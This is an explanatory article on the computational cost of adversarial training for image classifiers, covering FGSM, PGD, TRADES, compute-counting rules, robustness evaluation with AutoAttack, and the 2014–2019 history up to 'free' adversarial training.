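# The Training Cost of Adversarial Training for Image Classifiers

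## What adversarial training does and how its cost is counted

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an attack has altered to make the model fail. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An ordinary classifier with excellent test results will often mislabel a picture after a change too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training is among the few defences that have withstood strong attacks, but its standard form computes an attack at every update of the network, so it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Is this extra computation necessary for robustness, or does it result from the way researchers compute the attack?

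AI safety researchers care about the cost of adversarial training because it is a candidate method for keeping AI systems reliable on inputs chosen to make them misbehave. A large added cost would hurt the method's training competitiveness, which is the ability to train a safe system for about the cost of a less safe rival. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took the lack of a strong defence for even a simple image dataset as a sign that making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or impossible.

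### The attacks and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The change to any one pixel usually has a cap, called the perturbation radius and written ε. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers state the radius in units of 1/255. The usual choice is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 or 2/255 for ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs.

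Small changes to pixels can do so much damage because their effects add up across the whole picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results to get a score. An attacker who can change every value by up to ε raises the score most by increasing values with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so at a radius of 8/255 the score can rise by about 96 times the average weight magnitude, even though each value changes by at most about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

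That trick is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Write θ for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The perturbation δ is then

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack runs the image forward through the network to compute the loss, then backward to compute the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss. It then changes every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. For a linear classifier, no other perturbation that changes each value by at most ε increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε set to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

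In a deep network the loss curves, and one long step in the direction that looked worst at the starting point can miss the real weak spot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several short steps instead and corrects its direction after each. The version with K steps, PGD-K, works like this:

1. Start from a random perturbation inside the allowed radius.
2. Run the perturbed picture forward and backward through the network to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture.
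3. Move every pixel value a short distance α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, clip it back to ε.
5. Go back to item 2 until the attack has made K moves.

One pass through items 2 to 4 is an attack step. For CIFAR-10, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of 2/255 each inside a radius of 8/255. They also gave adversarial training the objective that most later work has kept:

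min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over pictures and their labels, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation that most increases the network's loss on a given picture. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, each update runs PGD on a batch of pictures and then adjusts the weights as usual, using the perturbed pictures instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut by showing that, if the attack has found the true worst case, descending the gradient there also lowers the whole objective. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold, since these networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in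 the runs of Mądry and colleagues.

The number K comes in only because nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, and it appears nowhere in the objective. The compute that adversarial training requires therefore depends on how good an approximation it needs. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD is a good one. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same picture, repeated this for several pictures, and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. One random start therefore seems to reach about as high a loss as any gradient-based search. This result does not show whether a network must train against an attack that strong to resist it.

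### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it depends on which attack is used. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, a loss that counts of computation do not include.

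Weak tests are a particular hazard for cheap training methods. Training can leave a network with gradients that point an attack in useless directions, and such a network looks robust to any attack that relies on them while adversarial examples remain all around. The standard safeguard is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together from four attacks:

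- a form of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same attack with a different loss, one that keeps its gradient even when the network is extremely confident;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks use the same settings for every network, so nobody can tune the test to favour a new defence, even by accident.

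Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while that of another defence fell from 31.4% to zero. The variety of attacks also matters. FAB found no adversarial examples for one network, but Square Attack alone cut that network's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

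AutoAttack was still the standard test in April 2026, when *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) used it to compare more than twenty fast training methods and measured their cost in GPU time and peak memory. The test itself takes a lot of computation, since its two PGD variants alone can take 1,000 gradient steps per image, compared with the usual seven or ten for an attack during training. But a developer runs it only once, on the finished network, and counts of training cost leave it out.

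### Counting in forward passes

The computation in a training update can be measured in forward passes. A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network from pixels to class scores. An ordinary update takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and about two for the backward pass. At each layer, the backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue backward, and another for the layer's weights, which is needed to update them. Each gradient takes roughly as much arithmetic as the layer's forward computation.

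An attack step changes the image but not the weights, so software can skip computing the weight gradients. The backward pass then takes about as much compute as one forward pass, and the whole attack step takes about as much as two. Bartoldson and colleagues count this way. By this count, K attack steps followed by one weight update take as much compute as 2K + 3 forward passes. An ordinary update takes as much as 3, so adversarial training multiplies the compute per update by (2K + 3)/3.

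Other researchers count every attack step as a full forward and backward pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, assumed that computing the gradient for the picture takes about as much compute as computing the gradient for the weights. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, used the same count and assumed that a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass. Each attack step then takes as much compute as 3 forward passes, an update with K attack steps takes 3K + 3, and the multiplier over standard training is K + 1.

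| Attack steps (K) | Forward passes, input gradient only | Multiplier, (2K + 3)/3 | Forward passes, full pass per step | Multiplier, K + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.67 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 17 | 5.67 | 24 | 8 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.67 | 33 | 11 |

Both rules are linear in K, and for long attacks the lower estimate is about two thirds of the higher one. Other published figures are looser. Shafahi and colleagues gave a slowdown of 3 to 30 times, a range that mostly reflects how many attack steps people chose. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives a factor of K, which includes the attack's gradients but not the weight update at the end.

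The loss function adds something as well. Plain PGD training scores the network on perturbed pictures only. TRADES, a widely used alternative from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, scores it on the clean picture and adds a penalty if a perturbation can change the answer:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

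In this formula, f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for picture x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one list of probabilities differs from another. Raising the weight β trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. The attack in TRADES alters the picture to increase the divergence between the network's outputs for the clean and altered versions. It must start from a tiny random change, because at the clean picture the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

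Bartoldson and colleagues measured an update with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss at 27 forward passes and explained the figure item by item:

| Part of the update | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, 2 each | 20 |
| Clean picture, to get the answer that the attack pushes against | 1 |
| Clean and perturbed pictures, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

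A TRADES update takes 27 units of computation, nine times the 3 units of an ordinary update. One of the 27 is avoidable, since the program runs the clean image twice and could store the first output. Plain PGD-10 takes 23 units on the same count, so TRADES adds about 17%. Debenedetti and colleagues report a smaller increase of 8% with ten attack steps, and 30% with one. In both accounts, TRADES adds a fixed amount of computation per update, so the percentage increase is largest when the attack has few steps.

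Counts of arithmetic need to be checked against measured training times, which Wong and colleagues published for three kinds of adversarial training. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with each, using one graphics card. They gave no time for an ordinary epoch (one pass through the training set), but the time for an epoch of "free" adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, can be used instead. That method uses a single backward pass for both the weights and the perturbation, so an epoch takes about as long as an ordinary one.

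| Method | Seconds per epoch | Ratio to "free" | (2K + 3)/3 predicts | K + 1 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" | 13.08 | 1 | | |
| FGSM (K = 1) | 25.36 | 1.94 | 1.67 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 104.94 | 8.02 | 5.67 | 8 |

The K + 1 rule fits almost exactly, probably because the software computed the full set of gradients at every attack step and discarded the weight gradients. The timings of Shafahi and colleagues, from a larger network and different code, fit it less closely. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and PGD-7 training took 5,418, a ratio of 6.9. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ordinary training took 811 minutes, PGD-2 took 2,053 and PGD-7 took 5,157, ratios of 2.5 and 6.4. If the runs contained equal numbers of updates, all three ratios fall between the predictions of the two rules, which are 2.33 and 3 for two steps, and 5.67 and 8 for seven.

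It seems reasonable, then, to treat (2K + 3)/3 as roughly the multiplier that careful code can achieve and K + 1 as the multiplier for straightforward code. For PGD-7, moving from straightforward to careful code cuts the multiplier by 29% without changing the attack or the trained network, so at least that much of it depends on the software.

### Cost per update, cost to a target and the total bill

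So far, cost has meant cost per update or per epoch, which give the same ratio. "Cost" can also mean the computation needed to reach a given robust accuracy, or the total cost of a training run. These three measures can change independently.

A method with shorter epochs doesn't always finish training sooner. In timings by Wong and colleagues, an epoch of PGD-7 took eight times as long as an epoch of "free" training. But PGD-7 needed 10 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy and "free" training needed 80, so both took about 17.5 minutes. Their paper also says that FGSM training is "no more costly than standard training in practice" and that one epoch of it takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs. These statements are consistent because the first is about total training time with a faster schedule and the second is about a single epoch.

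The compute needed to reach a target accuracy also depends on the target. In the same set of experiments, a longer PGD-7 run reached 50.7%, while the best results for FGSM and "free" training were both about 46%. The three methods can therefore be compared at a target of 45%, but not at 50%, which neither FGSM nor "free" training reached in these experiments.

Total training compute is roughly the number of images processed, times the operations in one image's forward pass, times three, times the multiplier per update. Attempts to raise robust accuracy have increased the first two factors as well as the last. Debenedetti and colleagues trained WideResNets of several sizes. The smallest needs 10.5 billion arithmetic operations for a forward pass on one image, and the largest needs 77.6 billion. This 7.4-fold difference is about as much as the PGD-10 attack adds on the lower count. They also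 compared schedules of 100 and 400 epochs, a further factor of four.

Training the smallest of those networks with plain PGD-10 for 100 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, at 23 forward passes per update. Bartoldson and colleagues, who fitted scaling laws (formulas that predict robustness from model and dataset size), used more than 10²¹ operations to train their best network on 300 million synthetic images. That is over 800 times as many, although adversarial training multiplied the computation per update by a similar factor in both runs (nine in theirs and 7.67 in the small one). Without the attack, their run would still have taken more than 10²⁰ operations, several hundred times as many as ordinary training of the small network.

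## From one attack step to thirty, 2014 to 2019

The first adversarial training was too slow for routine use. Christian Szegedy and co-workers, who described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, found each one by running a general-purpose optimisation program on the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the expense of that search as one reason why nobody had experimented with such training extensively. Their own attack, FGSM, needs a single gradient. In 2014 they built it into training by giving equal weight to each picture and its perturbed copy:

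½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

One forward and backward pass on the clean image gives both the weight gradient for the first term of the loss and the pixel gradient for the attack. A second pass, on the perturbed image, gives the weight gradient for the other term. An efficient implementation therefore needs about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε set to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. FGSM fooled an ordinarily trained network on 89.4% of test images, and adversarial training cut that error rate to 17.9%. Computing the gradient was worthwhile, because a network trained on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Random changes mostly cancel when the network sums over many pixels. But all these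 error rates are for FGSM examples, the same kind used in adversarial training.

### One step on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step adversarial training to ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time, on 50 machines. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and they applied it to only half the pictures in each batch. The attack therefore increased the computation per update by only a third to a half, depending on the counting rule.

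One-step adversarial training helped against the one-step attack but did little against a multi-step version. Under the one-step attack at a radius of 16/255, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the same attack in about 20 small steps, the adversarially trained network scored 1.5%, against 0.7% for an ordinary one. Even at a radius of 2/255 the two networks were close, at 29.1% and 23.3%.

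They also tried iterative attacks during training, which took a lot of computation, significantly lowered clean accuracy and did not make the networks robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. So in 2016, neither single-step nor iterative adversarial training worked on ImageNet.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on plain FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean pictures and 87.0% of pictures that FGSM had perturbed by 16/255. They called this higher accuracy on perturbed pictures label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single step leaves a simple, predictable pattern in the picture, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the pattern. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label.

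The effect may not require the true label, however. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, saw it with attacks built without that label, and argued that it can arise in any network trained on one-step examples.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained the failure more generally in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Single-step training minimises the loss on the examples the attack produces. This loss can fall in two ways. The network can become robust throughout the allowed radius, or its loss surface can become sharply curved close to each image, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction and the attack produces weak examples. The second outcome, called gradient masking, is possible because the weights being trained also determine how strong the attack is.

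Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this in Kurakin and colleagues' network. The one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version.

If the distortion is confined to the immediate surroundings of each picture, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea:

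1. Move every pixel value by α, up or down at random, where α is smaller than ε.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point.
3. Use the remaining ε − α for a single step based on the sign of that gradient.

The attack still needs only one gradient. With α set to half of ε, it raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random start raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step from the original picture worked better than one based on the network's own gradient.

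Tramèr and colleagues also trained a small MNIST network on these random-start examples for 100 epochs. The network classified more than 90% of the random-start examples correctly, but only 18.0% of test images under a 20-step PGD attack. The result came from one small network on handwritten digits, but it seemed to be strong evidence against single-step training with a random start. Wong and colleagues got a very different result in 2020.

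Tramèr and colleagues instead computed some of the training perturbations on other, already trained networks, whose gradients the new network could not distort. Under attacks transferred from other networks, this cut Inception v3's worst error rate from 40.8% to 33.4%. Iterative attacks that used the network's own gradients succeeded about as often as before.

### Seven steps on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues argued for using more computation in training. Under their min-max objective, if the highest loss within the radius is small, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. This guarantee depends on finding that highest loss, so they wanted the strongest attack they could run. Their PGD restarts found perturbations that lay far apart but had similar losses, and the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much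 better than PGD, and therefore that a network able to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system need only be safe against attackers with limited computation.

Their comparison of training methods on CIFAR-10 was more persuasive than the analogy. It used one wide residual network and a radius of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-7 | Under PGD-20 |
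|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is more accurate on FGSM-perturbed images than on clean ones, an effect called label leaking, but its accuracy against PGD is zero. Training with seven-step PGD instead raises that accuracy to about 46%.

Mądry and colleagues ran the seven-step attack only once per batch. They saw no benefit in restarting it, since every image would get a new random start in the next epoch. On MNIST, where they allowed a much larger radius of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, they used 40 steps, and the network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. The number of steps therefore did not rise steadily from year to year, though 40 steps take little compute on a tiny network with small grey images.

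Robustness also required a larger network. Adversarial training has to put a picture's whole neighbourhood, not just the picture itself, on the right side of the boundary between classes, which can require a much more complicated boundary. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning every picture to the same class, though ordinary training of the same networks worked. On CIFAR-10, making the layers of their residual network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy after PGD-7 training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and its accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.7% to 45.8%.

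The wider network needed far more computation. The arithmetic in a convolutional layer grows with the product of its input and output channels, so making both ten times wider multiplies it by about 100. The attack then multiplied the computation further. Shafahi and colleagues reported that PGD-7 training of the wide network took about four days on one Titan X graphics card.

### The rival defences of 2018

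Four days of training was a long time for 46% accuracy, and other researchers were reporting better results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning that something in the defence kept an attacker from getting a useful gradient. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

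Athalye and colleagues used fairly simple attacks. If a defence processed the picture with an operation that has no gradient, they ran that operation normally on the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If a defence changed the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. One ImageNet defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, but averaging the gradient reduced that to zero.

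One of the broken defences turned each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, called a thermometer encoding, and trained against a seven-step attack designed for such strings, though the steps were weak. The reported robust accuracy was 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, well below what Mądry and colleagues had achieved without the encoding.

Only two of the nine defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. The network of Mądry and colleagues still scored 47% under attack. The other defence was the method of Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, which needs less computation. It runs iterative attacks on a first network, adds the resulting examples to the training set, and then trains a second network with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues could not lower its claimed accuracy either, but that accuracy was only about 16% at a radius of roughly 4/255, where PGD training kept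 more than 70%.

PGD training thus became the default more because its reported accuracy was genuine than because it was high. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (May 2018) summarized the work of Mądry and colleagues in two lessons, to train against strong attacks and to use a network with enough capacity. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet made the method work on ImageNet.

### Ten and thirty steps on ImageNet

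Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) set out to fill that gap in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They trained Inception v3 on 53 P100 graphics cards, including three backups, for about six days per run, or roughly 7,600 card-hours. Their tests used up to ten attack steps, but the paper gives no separate number for training. If training also used ten, each update took about 11 times the ordinary computation on the higher count and nearly 8 times on the lower. Training and testing both used targeted attacks, which try to make the network choose a particular wrong class. Kannan and colleagues considered targeted attacks more meaningful than counting any mistake on ImageNet, where many classes are near-identical dog breeds.

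PGD training on a mix of clean and perturbed images reached only 3.9% robust accuracy at a radius of 16/255, up from 1.5% for the earlier single-step network. Kannan and colleagues then added "logit pairing", a penalty on the difference between the network's logits (raw class scores) for a clean image and for its perturbed copy. This raised robust accuracy to 27.9%, with a clean accuracy of 72%.

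Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran a longer attack on the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, and reported the results in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the number of steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 cut accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Logit pairing had made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released models but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. It is therefore unclear whether the original 27.9% was wrong, but a ten-step test could not have established it.

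Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used thirty attack steps in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. Each update took about 31 times the ordinary computation on the higher count and 21 times on the lower; Xie and colleagues put it at about 30. They split each batch of 4,096 pictures across 128 V100 graphics cards and trained for 110 epochs. Training took about 38 hours for a 101-layer residual network and about 52 hours for a 152-layer one, or roughly 4,900 and 6,700 card-hours. Both totals are lower than that of Kannan and colleagues despite the longer attack, partly because the V100 is a faster card, so card-hours are a poor guide to the multiplier.

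This time the robustness held up under a long attack. The 152-layer network had 52.5% accuracy under a ten-step targeted attack with a radius of 16/256, and 39.2% under 2,000 steps, by which point further steps were lowering accuracy very little. Xie and colleagues also added blocks that smooth the network's internal feature maps, the "denoising" of their title, and these raised the two figures to 55.7% and 42.6%. Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, and only about three points came from the new design. Adversarial training lowered the 152-layer network's accuracy on clean images from 78.9% to 62.3%.

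These accuracies are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10, because Xie and colleagues picked the target class at random from the 1,000 available. Making a model predict a randomly chosen class is much harder than making it predict any wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues had already argued, about logit pairing, that a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks.

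### Did robustness need a strong attack?

In four years the multiplier had gone from about 2 to about 30. The table gives the lower and higher counts where they differ.

| Work | Dataset | Attack steps in training | Multiplier per update | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | MNIST | 1 | about 2 | not stated |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | ImageNet | 1, on half of each batch | 1.3 to 1.5 | 50 machines |
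| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 5.7 to 8 | one Titan X, about 4 days |
| Kannan and colleagues, 2018 | ImageNet | 10, if as in the tests | 7.7 to 11 | 53 P100s, about 6 days |
| Xie and colleagues, 2018 | ImageNet | 30 | 21 to 31 | 128 V100s, 38 to 52 hours |

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues described the prevailing view that a network's robustness depends on the strength of the attack used in training. On this view, training with fast one-step attacks protects only against other one-step attacks, and each further step requires another pass through the network. The added computation put adversarial training on large datasets out of reach for most organisations.

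The claim about computation was simple arithmetic, at least for PGD as everyone then ran it. The claim about strength had good evidence behind it, but the evidence was narrower than the conclusion. Three groups had between them seen single-step training fail under iterative attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, though, the training attack started at the clean image and moved the full permitted distance in one step, which is exactly the situation in which a model benefits from gradient masking. Only Tramèr and colleagues had tested a random start, and only on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues themselves thought FGSM was a reasonable training attack at small radii, where the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to land near the result of PGD.

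Training with more attack steps did not reliably produce robustness either. Kurakin and colleagues had seen no benefit from iterative training on ImageNet, and thermometer encoding and the released logit-pairing models had both failed despite being trained with iterative attacks. Xie and colleagues, who trained with thirty steps, reached roughly 50% accuracy under a ten-step attack, compared with 3.9% for Kannan and colleagues. This comparison does not show whether the thirty steps caused the gap, because the two groups also used different networks and batch sizes, and only Kannan and colleagues mixed clean pictures into the training. Neither paper compares different numbers of training steps with everything else held fixed.

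Shafahi and colleagues compared different numbers of attack steps on CIFAR-100. Under a 20-step attack, ordinary training gave 0% robust accuracy, PGD-2 training 17.1% and PGD-7 training 22.8%. The first two steps added 17 points and took about as much extra time as one and a half ordinary training runs, while the next five added fewer than six points and took as much extra time as nearly four ordinary runs. Going from two steps to seven also lowered clean accuracy from 67.9% to 59.9%. These results suggest that training time rises linearly with the number of steps while the gain in robustness flattens early, and that most of the extra time went to the last few points of robustness.

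Some researchers were already trying to avoid the long attack. In November 2018, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* proposed training with a single PGD step, or two on ImageNet, for speed. It treated gradient masking as the real problem and tried to prevent it with targeted attacks and random noise at the start of the attack, instead of more steps.

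## Reusing gradients to save passes, 2019

For each weight update, PGD training runs K backward passes to compute pixel gradients for the attack and one more to compute weight gradients. A single pass can compute both kinds of gradient. In spring 2019, two groups used this fact to reduce the computation adversarial training needs without returning to plain FGSM.

### How "free" training works

An ordinary backward pass computes the gradient for the inputs of every layer except the first, whose inputs are the pixels. One more operation at the first layer gives the pixel gradient. Shafahi and colleagues take the weight gradients and the pixel gradient from the same pass, so the attack adds almost no computation.

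One pass allows only one attack step, however, because the next step needs a gradient at the newly perturbed picture. Their solution is minibatch replay, which means training on the same minibatch (the group of pictures in one update) m times in a row. The method, Free-m, works like this:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero and divide the planned number of epochs by m.
2. Take a minibatch and add δ to its pictures.
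3. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient of the loss for the weights and for the pixels.
4. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
5. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and clip δ back into the allowed radius.
6. Repeat items 2 to 5 on the same pictures until they have had m updates.
7. Move to the next minibatch and keep δ as it is.

The attack is cruder than PGD. Each step has length ε, four times as long as the steps Mądry and colleagues used. Because δ starts at zero, the change to any pixel value is always −ε, 0 or ε. Each step also uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, so the gradient is slightly out of date.

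Item 7 gives each new picture the perturbation made for the picture in the same position in the previous minibatch. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, where the paper was published, objected that this choice was unjustified and untested. The leftover perturbation has little to do with the new picture, so it works roughly like a random start. Wong and colleagues later argued that the method produced robust networks mainly because it started away from the clean picture.

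If m is 8 and the ordinary schedule is 200 epochs, free training goes through the dataset 25 times. On each pass, every image is used in eight weight updates. The first update uses the image with only the leftover perturbation, and each later update follows one more attack step, so the eighth uses an image that has had seven. Over the full run, each image contributes to 200 weight updates, as in ordinary training, and receives 200 attack steps. PGD-7 over 200 epochs makes the same number of weight updates per image but takes 1,400 attack steps.

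### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shafahi and colleagues trained the same wide residual network with each method. Robust accuracy here is for PGD-20 at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 | 78.8% | 0.0% | 811 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 | 69.2% | 15.4% | 816 |
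| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 767 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 | 62.1% | 25.9% | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 | 59.3% | 25.2% | 776 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 | 59.9% | 22.8% | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took five minutes longer than ordinary training and about a seventh as long as PGD-7 training. The free-trained network's robust accuracy was one point higher than the PGD-7 network's. Five repeated runs gave nearly identical results. On CIFAR-100, the free-trained network beat the PGD-7 network by about three points in robust accuracy and two in clean accuracy.

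The free-trained network lost its lead on CIFAR-10 under a stronger test. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released networks, it scored 41.5% and the PGD-7 network scored 44.0%. They also ran 100-step PGD with several step sizes. The free-trained network led by 45.6% to 44.8% with steps of ε/4, the size common in earlier tests, but trailed by 44.5% to 44.9% with steps of ε/10. The PGD-7 network's score barely changed between the two, so the free-trained network's loss surface may be rougher at a fine scale.

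Shafahi and colleagues had looked for such roughness by plotting the loss around two test pictures, and found similar, smooth surfaces for both training methods. The plots are good evidence against the severe gradient masking seen in FGSM training, but they could easily miss a difference in roughness that changes accuracy by two or three points. The lead on CIFAR-100 was measured only with PGD, since Croce and Hein did not include those networks.

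In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10 at a range of perturbation radii. They found that free training, like FGSM training, is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Larger radii make this failure worse.

### Why clean accuracy falls as m grows

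Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10. This is partly because a larger m gives each image more attack steps, and stronger training attacks usually lower clean accuracy. Replay can also do harm without any attack, because several updates in a row on one minibatch fit the weights to those few images, and the network then goes longer without seeing the rest. Shafahi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the informative images of one class fall in the first few minibatches, so the network may forget the class by the end of the epoch.

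"Adversarial Training for Free!" measured the effect of replay alone by training networks on replayed minibatches of clean images. Small values of m made little difference, but large values reduced accuracy drastically. Even at m = 16, accuracy stayed above the 87.3% that PGD-7 training gave on CIFAR-10. Replay alone therefore lowered accuracy by less than eight points at m = 16, while free training lowered it by nine at m = 8, so at least some of that loss came from the attack.

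Shafahi and colleagues wrote that increasing m requires no extra computation. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this holds only while m is smaller than the total number of epochs. With 200 epochs and m = 200, the network would train on each image 200 times in a row and then never again. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) also criticised replay for the risk of forgetting, and proposed reusing gradient information from one epoch to the next instead.

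### ImageNet

Free training made adversarial training on ImageNet practical on a single workstation. Shafahi and colleagues trained each ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, in about two days on four P100 graphics cards. To their knowledge, these were the first ImageNet models successfully trained to be robust against untargeted attacks.

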